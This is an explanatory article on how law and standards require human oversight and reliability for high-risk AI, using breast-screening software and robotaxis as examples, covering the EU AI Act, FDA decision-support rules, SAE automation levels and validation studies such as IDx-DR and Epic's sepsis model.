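# Human control and reliability requirements for high-risk AI in healthcare and autonomous vehicles

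## What it means to require human control and reliability

Legislators, regulators and standards bodies require high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) to be reliable and under human control. AI is high-risk if its failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, and the law therefore places it under extra duties. One example is breast-screening software, which marks any patch on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) that looks like cancer and attaches a score. A radiologist then examines the image and decides whether to call the patient back. Another example is the robotaxi, which carries passengers without a human driver while staff in an operations centre answer the queries it sends. A missed tumour or a misread junction can be fatal. False alarms also do harm, by causing a needless biopsy or an emergency stop in fast traffic.

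The provider is the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. A robotaxi company is often both.

Safety means that the risk of harm stays at a level people have judged acceptable. Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task to a stated level under stated conditions, so a claim of reliability is incomplete without the task, level and conditions. Human control is people's power to determine what a system does and to correct or stop it. Human oversight is a narrower term, common in legal texts, for the arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, override or stop a system in use.

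A system can have either human control or reliability without the other. Suppose screening software finds tumours as well as the best radiologists, but its results automatically trigger recall letters and nobody at the clinic can change them. The software is reliable, but it is not under human control. A prototype robotaxi on a test track is under human control if an alert engineer sits at the wheel, but it is unreliable if the engineer has to correct it every few hundred metres. Neither property guarantees safety. A car that always stops when its sensors disagree is reliable in that respect, but it could stop on a level crossing and endanger its passengers. Similarly, a radiologist with full authority over the screening software can overrule a correct warning.

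### Where people can have control

Policy discussions often speak of a human "in the loop", as if there were one loop and one place in it. There are at least five places:

- Deciding each case. The system advises and a person makes every decision, as the radiologist does with each mammogram. This is the most direct form of control and the most expensive, since every decision takes up somebody's time.
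- Supervising and intervening. The system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong, like a driver who keeps an eye on the road while the car steers.
- Advising from a distance. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere might confirm that a robotaxi may cross a solid line to get round roadworks, while the car continues to drive itself. Remote driving is a different arrangement, in which the person elsewhere steers and brakes.
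- Setting limits in advance. Engineers, managers and regulators fix where and for whom the system may operate. For a driverless car these limits form the operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the provider designed it. For the screening software they include the types of scanner, the group of patients and the score above which it raises a flag.
- Withdrawing permission. A hospital can switch the software off, and a regulator can suspend a robotaxi company's permit. This is slow, but it affects every later case at once.

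In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. This suits a mammogram, which can wait an hour for a person to review it, better than a robotaxi. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 14 metres every second, so most of the control over a collision has to come from decisions people made months earlier.

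### Automation levels and decision support

The usual scale for describing how a human and a vehicle divide the work of driving comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The table summarises the levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | What the system does while active | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly, at most | Drives |
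| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly and corrects at once |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain | Stays ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Performs the whole task within its domain and handles its own failures | Nothing |
| 5 | As level 4, wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

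SAE International uses the term automated driving system (ADS) only for levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task. At level 3, a person called the fallback user must be ready to take over. When a level 4 system cannot continue, it brings the car to a stable stopped state by itself, called the minimal risk condition. Driverless robotaxis are level 4. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is level 2 despite its name, and Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which Germany approved in 2021 for use in motorway traffic, is level 3.

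In 2021, SAE and the International Organization for Standardization clarified the border between levels 3 and 4, which had caused confusion, and added terms for remote support (SAE International, *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation*, 2021). That border determines whether a human must take over when the system fails. The levels do not rank driving quality, so a level 2 car with an attentive driver may be safer than a level 4 car.

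Medicine uses a coarser distinction, between decision support and autonomous AI. Decision support, such as the mammography software, gives a recommendation to a person who then decides. Autonomous medical AI issues a diagnosis or a prescription without a clinician deciding the individual case, as some software does when it screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease.

The EDPS warns that decision support becomes automation in practice when a person accepts a recommendation mainly because a computer produced it. Some scholars call this arrangement "quasi-automation". The EDPS gives the example of police officers in Durham, England, who had the final say over whom to charge and whom to send to rehabilitation, but frequently followed a risk score. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, it advises the deployer to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and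 organise oversight accordingly, though it does not conclude that every recommendation system is an automated decision-maker. Under this advice, a hospital whose radiologists relied heavily on a system's flags would have to examine what they do with those flags as well as who signs the report.

### How the demand entered policy

The current pairing of human control with reliability took shape over a few weeks in 2019. On 8 April, an expert group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The first two of its seven requirements are "human agency and oversight" and "technical robustness and safety". The guidelines describe three approaches to oversight: human-in-the-loop, where a person takes part in individual decisions; human-on-the-loop, where a person supervises and intervenes if necessary; and human-in-command,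 where people decide how the system should work overall and whether to use it. The robustness requirement calls for accurate, reliable and reproducible systems with a fallback plan.

Ministers of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, on 22 May 2019. It binds governments politically but not legally. The current text calls for a "capacity for human agency and oversight" and for systems that function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. In 2024, the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

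On 28 June 2021, the World Health Organization issued its first global report on AI in health, which set out six guiding principles (WHO, 2021). Under the principle on human autonomy, people should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. The EU's AI Act has since made human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems.

### Tracking and tracing

All these texts leave much unsaid about what separates having control from merely sitting near the controls. Philosophers had met the same problem in the debate on autonomous weapons, where diplomats and campaigners agreed on "meaningful human control" but not on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed an answer and extended it to self-driving cars. They argue that being in the loop is not enough if the job is to press a button whenever a light comes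 on, and they set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond both to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. For the facts they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement "this scan shows cancer". The software tracks P if two conditionals hold:

- if P were false, the software would not report P;
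- if P were true, the software would report P.

Both requirements cover cases that have not happened, so a good score on past cases is not enough to show that a system meets them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, medical software trained on data in which most cancer cases came from one specialist hospital could learn to recognise that hospital's scanner, do well in testing and fail at the next clinic. Since no real system meets these requirements perfectly, the two philosophers accept that people must set a threshold for sufficient reliability.

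The moral reasons a robotaxi should track include all the traffic rules set by public authorities and some unwritten conventions of the road, but not an individual motorist's personal interpretation of them. In screening, an obvious candidate is clinicians' view of how many false alarms are acceptable for each tumour found. If that view changes, the threshold for a flag should change too. The definition doesn't specify whose reasons count, so people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about that. A system may even track bad reasons faithfully, so meaningful human control does not make a system good. The condition also lets engineers improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

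The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand two things: what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where responsibility for the crash traces back to the decision to drink. Tracing fails if no single person has both kinds of understanding. Suppose the engineers know that screening software is weak on dense breast tissue but assume that radiologists will catch its mistakes, while the radiologists accept responsibility but overrate the software. Nobody satisfies the condition, even though everyone is acting in good faith. For a robotaxi, the natural candidate is a manager who knows the car's limits, approves the streets and hours of service, and expects to answer for the result.

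### Four conditions for effective oversight

On this account, a system can be under human control even when nobody is monitoring it, since the person who satisfies the account may be a designer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask the more specific question of when a person whose job is to oversee a system actually reduces its risks. They answer that the person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

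Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. The radiologist has it if the clinic acts on her decision when she disagrees with the software. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option" (Sterz et al.), and so is an objection that colleagues ignore by default. A remote adviser may have causal power over the robotaxi's route around roadworks but not over whether it hits a child who runs into the road, because the collision would happen before the adviser could reply.

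Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would avert the harm. The radiologist has the image and her training, but she also needs some idea of where the software tends to fail. The remote adviser joins partway through an event and has to rely on what the cameras show.

Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which takes sustained attention. The paper gives the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where the work is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. A radiologist at the end of a long shift has a similar problem.

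The remaining condition, fitting intentions, is that the person wants to reduce the risk. Ordinary management practices can undermine it. If a radiologist must write a report every time she overrides the software, she may let a doubtful result stand. Operations staff whose bonuses depend on keeping the cars moving have a reason not to stop one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that interface designers cannot rule out bad intentions, but says that satisfying and motivating work should make good ones more likely.

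The four conditions for effective oversight are power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Each comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A person who lacks the power, the knowledge or the self-control to prevent a harm is therefore not morally responsible for it, even if their job description says they are. People in that position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had one.

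### Correcting a system that is usually right

Developers often build these systems because people make mistakes, and deployers then appoint the same people to catch the system's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues call this ironic and name medical diagnostics as a typical case. A hypothetical example shows why catching those mistakes is hard. Suppose that in every 1,000 scans, the screening software misreads 1 and a radiologist misreads 5 others. They will disagree on 6 scans, and the software will be right on 5 of those. If the radiologist always defers to the software, 1 error remains, compared with 5 if she always overrules it. She improves on the software only if she can pick out the one disagreement in six where she is right, which comes up about once in 20 working days at 50 scans a day.

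Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, also becomes more likely the better a system works. It is then reasonable for people to attend to other things, which leaves them less attentive during the system's rare failures. However, Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators did catch automated errors. They also cite a design in which the software offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, it is accepted automatically; otherwise, a person chooses among the answers. This design raised accuracy on some tasks.

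Designs that rely on the system to hand over control depend on it detecting its own uncertainty. The EDPS lists among the flawed assumptions about oversight the belief that systems will hand over control in unusual situations. In a fatal 2016 crash, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. The driver was responsible for supervising the car, but the car could not warn the driver about a truck it had not detected.

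## Which systems carry the duties, and what the law demands

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight and reliability legal duties that authorities can enforce with fines. It relies on older product-safety laws, rather than a new assessment of risk, to decide which products are high-risk. As a result, breast-screening software will have to meet the Act's requirements directly, while self-driving cars will have to meet them only to the extent that vehicle law adopts them.

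### A scan reader and a car under the AI Act

Under Article 6(1) of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws. The screening software is itself a medical device, and because its output informs a diagnosis, it belongs at least to class IIa. From that class upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products, so the software is high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of medical devices that use AI are also high-risk. The exceptions are mainly class I devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves.

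The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A scheduling module inside a mammography machine would probably be excluded on this ground, but the screening software would not, because it is a whole product.

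The amendment also moved the start date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the duties start may keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore be using a scan reader in 2030 that never had to satisfy the Act.

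How the Act applies to cars depends on the division of Annex I. The laws in Section A, such as the Medical Device Regulation, apply alongside the Act, while those in Section B, including the laws on vehicle approval, mostly apply instead of it. A level 3 driving system is high-risk under Article 6(1) because it is a safety component of a car that needs official approval before sale. But for Section B products, Article 2(2) removes nearly all the requirements that normally apply to high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

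Those two articles affect cars only through vehicle legislation. The Commission must take them into account when it writes rules on AI safety components in automated vehicles. The European Parliament and Council expect the laws in Section B to include corresponding requirements "in due course", but they set no date for vehicles. For now, the requirements for carmakers come from the EU's own rules on automated vehicles and the UN driving regulations. The Commission does not have to take the deployer's duties in Article 26 into account, so robotaxi operators may never face duties equivalent to those the Act places on hospitals.

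### Why medical devices stayed in Section A

The medical technology industry wanted the same treatment as carmakers. Its trade association, MedTech Europe, argued that device law already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance, so a second set would add paperwork and delay new products without raising the standard (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). The European Parliament agreed and supported moving the AI requirements into device law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted both sets of requirements to apply in parallel, and its position prevailed in the political agreement of 7 May 2026. Industrial machinery did move to Section B, after what MedTech Europe describes as sustained pressure from Germany.

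Recital 37 of the amendment says the Act complements product law without duplicating it, because the Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. That is a fair reason to keep scan readers in Section A, but it applies equally to industrial robots. Recital 42 justifies the move for machinery by the sector's "specific nature" and the overlap between the two laws, and no recital explains why the same reasoning does not extend to medical devices. The different treatment looks more like the outcome of a negotiation than a judgement that scan readers are riskier than robots.

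As a concession to industry, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. The scan reader's provider may therefore satisfy parts of Articles 14 and 15 through device law. Article 26 is outside this range, so the hospital's duties will not change. This arrangement may not last. Taylor Wessing points to a December 2025 Commission proposal that would make device law the main framework and leave the AI Act only a limited role, and MedTech Europe says it will pursue its case there.

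### Article 14: what the people in charge must be able to do

In its current wording, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them into the system or identifies them for the deployer to carry out.

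These measures must also deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act's definition, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers departures from the intended use that result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a provider might sell its software as an aid for radiologists who read every image in full. If busy radiologists predictably skim the images that the software hasn't flagged, the provider must account for this in the design.

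Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the people responsible for oversight to do:

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance. A single accuracy figure would not be enough. The radiologist needs to know, for example, that the software is weaker on dense breast tissue. Her department also needs running totals, because a fault that doubles the share of flagged scans shows up in weekly figures sooner than in any one image.
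- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives recommendations to a person who decides, as a scan reader does. A provider might put a warning in the manual. It could also hide the flags until the radiologist has recorded her own reading, though the article does not prescribe this.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean that 80 in 100 such patches turn out to be cancer, or only that the patch looks more suspicious than 80 in 100 others. Cancer is rare among women who attend screening, so the two meanings are far apart.
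- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The radiologist needs a way to enter a different conclusion, and the clinic's booking system has to follow her report instead of the flag.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or stop it so that it halts in a safe state. Switching off a scan reader is easy, since it moves nothing. Whether patients are then safe depends on the hospital having enough radiologists to read the scans without it.

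This list partly covers Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. Points (a) and (c) cover knowledge, and points (d) and (e) cover power. Point (b) helps somewhat with self-control, though awareness does not make a tired person alert. Nothing in the list concerns the radiologist's intentions, so it would not stop a hospital from paying her per scan.

### Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

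Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but gives no figure. The provider has to choose the metrics and declare them, with the levels achieved, in the instructions for use. For software that reads scans, the obvious metrics are sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. Overall accuracy would be of little use to the hospital, because if 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, software that never flags anybody is right 99.4% of the time.

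Robustness means the system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. When a scan reader receives a damaged file or an image from an unfamiliar scanner, it should reject the image instead of returning "no finding". The article adds a rule for systems that keep learning in use. If radiologists tend to follow the software's flags, and the software then learns from their decisions, its own mistakes become its training data. The provider must eliminate this feedback or reduce it as far as possible.

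The cybersecurity requirement covers attempts to manipulate the software's output as well as unauthorised access. An attacker might tamper with the training data, or alter a mammogram in ways that a person would not notice but that change the result. The provider needs measures to prevent, detect and respond to both.

### Article 26: what the hospital must do

The deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions exclude women with breast implants, the hospital must not run their scans through the software. To the extent that the hospital controls the input, it must also ensure the images are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.

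Article 26(2) requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A junior radiologist whose objections are ignored lacks the authority. Support should reasonably include time, though the article does not mention it. The 2026 amendment left this duty unchanged but softened the more general one in Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

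The hospital must monitor the system in use. If it has reason to think the software presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for screening, because women typically return after two or three years, and the hospital may be free to delete the logs long before anyone finds a cancer that the software missed.

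Staff and their representatives are entitled to know that they will be working with a high-risk system. The Act does not give patients the same right here, because its duty to inform people affected by a decision covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Other laws may still require a hospital to inform patients.

### Human review as an exemption in the United States

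American law on medical software uses human review for almost the opposite purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016, Congress took certain decision support out of the legal definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and has four criteria:

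- the software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional;
- it enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

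The EU requires providers of high-risk AI to make human oversight possible, whereas in the US, making independent review possible may exempt a product from device regulation. The breast-screening software cannot qualify for this exemption, however carefully radiologists check it, because it analyses a medical image. A program that compares a patient's record with treatment guidelines and shows the doctor which guideline it applied might qualify.

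The FDA's 2022 interpretation, which required software to offer a choice of options, had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the January 2026 guidance, the agency will not enforce the device rules merely because a program gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider how urgent a decision is and how far the software automates it when judging whether a clinician can really review the basis for a recommendation. A program that warns of a stroke therefore has a weaker claim to exemption from the device rules than one that suggests a drug for next month.

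Taking account of urgency is sensible, because a right to review is little use to a doctor with thirty seconds. But the criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so the provider does not have to show that doctors actually review the basis. Experiments on clinicians can measure whether they do.

In the EU, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, whereas in the US the manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test them and order recalls afterwards. The US standards were long written on the assumption that a human would drive, so they prescribed the equipment a driver needs. For example, the standard for brakes on light vehicles requires a foot control. The standards do not, however, require human oversight as such.

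This became a practical problem when companies designed cars without pedals. In 2016, NHTSA told Google that it could treat a self-driving system as the "driver" under some standards, but that it would have to amend the brake standard to remove the requirement for a foot control. Manufacturers that wanted to leave out the pedals have since had to seek exemptions. In 2022, NHTSA adapted its crash-protection standards to vehicles without a steering wheel. Proposals from 2026 would drop the requirement for a brake pedal and similar manual controls in vehicles that only an ADS drives.

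The case for dropping the brake pedal requirement is strong but limited. A pedal that nobody is meant to press does not make a robotaxi safer, but removing it takes away a person's means of stopping the car, and deleting the rule does not create a test of how well the ADS drives. Any assurance the pedal gave therefore has to come from elsewhere.

### Green's objection and Laux's reply

Rules that rely on human review assume that people can do the job. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. They rely too much on algorithms in some cases and too little in others, and they judge the accuracy of predictions poorly. Second, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial systems.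 An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm by promising that a person will check it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

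The objection concerns government algorithms, so it does not automatically apply to software that reads medical scans. Medical software must pass a conformity assessment and meet Article 15 whether or not a radiologist supervises it, which makes it harder for a bad product to enter a clinic just because a radiologist signs off on its output. But Article 14(2) directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Those risks are likely to include cases that were too hard for the engineers, and the Act does not require evidence that a radiologist can catch them.

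Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that human overseers are fallible and that the remedy lies in institutions, but is less ready to conclude that people generally fail, because the evidence on their biases is disputed and varies with the task. Laux draws instead on democratic theory. Elections, courts and the separation of powers guard against incompetent or dishonest officials by limiting the damage they can do, which is partly why people can trust the system. Oversight of AI could work in the same way.

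Laux proposes six principles, which a hospital could apply roughly as follows. Justification would require it to test whether radiologists correct the software's errors. Periodical mandates would require it to change its outside auditors from time to time, before they grow too close to the provider. Collective decisions would involve several people, although Laux doubts that pooling two people's views is enough to improve a judgement. Limited competence of institutions would prevent any one oversight body from acquiring all the power. Accountability would give patients a way to appeal or claim damages, and transparency would make the test results public.

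The principles can conflict, because an auditor who rotates out after three years takes their experience with them. More importantly, Laux expects the principles to work more reliably against bad incentives than against lack of competence, and Green's objection is strongest on competence. If radiologists cannot tell when the software is wrong, rotating the auditors will not teach them to. The principle of justification answers Green most directly, and Laux takes it largely from Green. So although Laux is replying to Green's objection, both want evidence that oversight works, which the Act does not expressly require.

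Laux also asks whether people should always be able to intervene. Some aircraft manufacturers let flight software overrule the pilot to prevent human error. During the negotiations on the Act, Parliament proposed that people should not interfere with a system where this would increase risk, but the final text of Article 14 contains no such limit.

### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Article 14(4)(b) appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that it will achieve much as it stands. A provider could treat it as a duty to notify and add a paragraph to the manual without reducing the radiologist's bias. A duty limited to awareness also does not cover effective measures that work in other ways, such as a lighter workload.

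The duty also falls on the provider, who is at best only one of the parties that should carry it. The provider controls the display and the instructions, but the hospital controls the shifts, the number of scans per hour and the training, all of which affect how far radiologists defer to the software. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "competence, training and support" in Article 26(2) should be read in light of Article 14, so that deployers share the duty. They also argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14(1) obliges providers to reduce the bias, not merely mention it. Both readings are plausible, but no court can have tested them on a scan reader because the duties do not yet apply.

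Automation bias is also hard to prove. One wrong decision is not enough evidence, because a radiologist who agreed with a false "no finding" might have missed the tumour anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the records. Time stamps could show that a radiologist had approved a long series of results within seconds. Errors are easier to establish in cancer screening, where biopsies and later scans eventually show whether most results were correct, than in fields such as hiring, where people disagree on what the correct decision would have been.

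Warnings about excessive reliance can also make users too distrustful. A radiologist who distrusts the software may reject correct flags and miss tumours that it found. Providers have some reason to encourage this distrust, since Article 14 mentions only excessive reliance, while the consequences of excessive doubt fall on hospitals and patients. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on excessive distrust.

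### Testing compliance: checklists and experiments

There is no settled way for an inspector to establish that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of options between two extremes. One extreme is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the radiologist has received training and been told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This approach is cheap and familiar from other product law, but a hospital could satisfy every item even if its radiologists never caught an error.

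At the other end of the range is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers count how often they notice wrong outputs and check whether they override correct ones. This measures effectiveness directly, but it takes money and expertise in psychology. The result may not hold at another hospital, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. This is a reasonable way to limit the expense, but it works only if the checklist can reveal doubt. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always explain afterwards why its design was the best available.

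Software that reads scans suits experiments better than most systems, since hospitals have archives of mammograms with known outcomes. But if the software misreads 1 scan in 1,000, a hospital would need about 20,000 scans to observe 20 errors. It could instead plant 20 errors among a few hundred archived scans. If the radiologists caught 15 of them, the measured detection rate would be 75%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 91%. The planted errors would also be far more frequent than real ones, so the radiologists might be more alert during the test than on an ordinary day.

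## Setting a reliability level and measuring it

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a figure, so someone has to choose a figure for each product and show that the product reaches it. In medicine, the usual measures are sensitivity and specificity, which companies measure in trials. Driving has no equivalent pair of measures, and people still disagree about which human driver an automated car should have to match.

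### Thresholds fixed before the trial

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine. It analyses photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness, and reports whether a patient has more than a mild form. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of IDx-DR on people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. The manufacturer funded the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and denied the manufacturer access to it until the data were final.

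With input from the FDA, the researchers set goals in advance of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Because a trial measures only a sample of patients, they also set lower limits for the statistical test. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, each with at most a 2.5% risk of a false success. They calculated that this would take at least 149 participants with the disease. To find enough of them, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar partway through the trial, and they corrected the specificity figure for this change.

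The researchers could fully analyse results from 819 of the 900 people enrolled. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who were ill and cleared 556 of the 621 who were not. After the planned adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both estimates exceeded their goals. The whole interval for specificity is above its goal, but the interval for sensitivity extends below its goal of 85%. The trial gives strong evidence that the software finds more than 75% of ill patients, and weaker evidence that it finds more than 85%.

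The result also depends on how one counts the people left out. Forty participants had no complete reference diagnosis. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The software could not give a result for another 33 because their photographs were too poor, and 10 of these people were ill. If those 10 count as missed, the software found 173 of 208 ill patients, or 83%. If the clinic refers everyone with unreadable photographs to a specialist, those 10 count as found, and sensitivity is 88%.

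The goal of 85% is higher than the rates ophthalmologists achieved in earlier studies, though it may look low for a system that works without a doctor. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Most of the cases the software missed were less urgent. It flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose disease, judged from the photographs, threatened their sight.

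Almost identical software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten points in the trial partly to the photographers, who were clinic staff with four hours of training, and partly to a stricter reference. For the reference, expert photographers took three-dimensional images covering more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images, so it could reveal disease that the software's images did not show. The trial figure is therefore a better guide to what a clinic should expect. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have installed the system.

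### How many alarms are right

Sensitivity and specificity do not tell a clinic how far to trust an alarm. Suppose 1,000 patients take a test with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, and 10% of them are ill. Of the 100 ill patients, the test flags 87 and misses 13. Of the 900 healthy patients, it clears 819 and flags 81. The clinic then has 168 alarms, of which 87 are right, or about half. The share of alarms that are right is the positive predictive value. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of patients who are ill, then

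positive predictive value = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

The same test performs very differently in groups where the disease is rarer or more common, as these figures for 1,000 patients show:

| Patients who are ill | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 88 | 16% |
| 10% | 87 | 81 | 52% |
| 24% | 209 | 68 | 75% |

The share of ill patients in the last row is close to that in the IDx-DR trial. A clinic with healthier patients should therefore expect a larger share of its alarms to be false, even if the software works as well as it did in the trial. Whether that is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. A false alarm for retinopathy leads to an eye examination, which takes time but does little harm. Software that triggered surgery would be unusable if half its alarms were false.

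### Epic's sepsis model

A model's performance can fall much further when hospitals adopt it without testing it on their own patients. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record systems, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

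The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives its sensitivity as 33% and its positive predictive value as 12%, which means that it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and that about seven of every eight alarms were false.

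Epic may have calculated its accuracy figure correctly, but it defined sepsis from billing codes, according to one of the researchers in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers considered that definition too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on the order may look accurate without giving the doctor new information. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that studies elsewhere produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, so no single figure described the model's reliability at every hospital.

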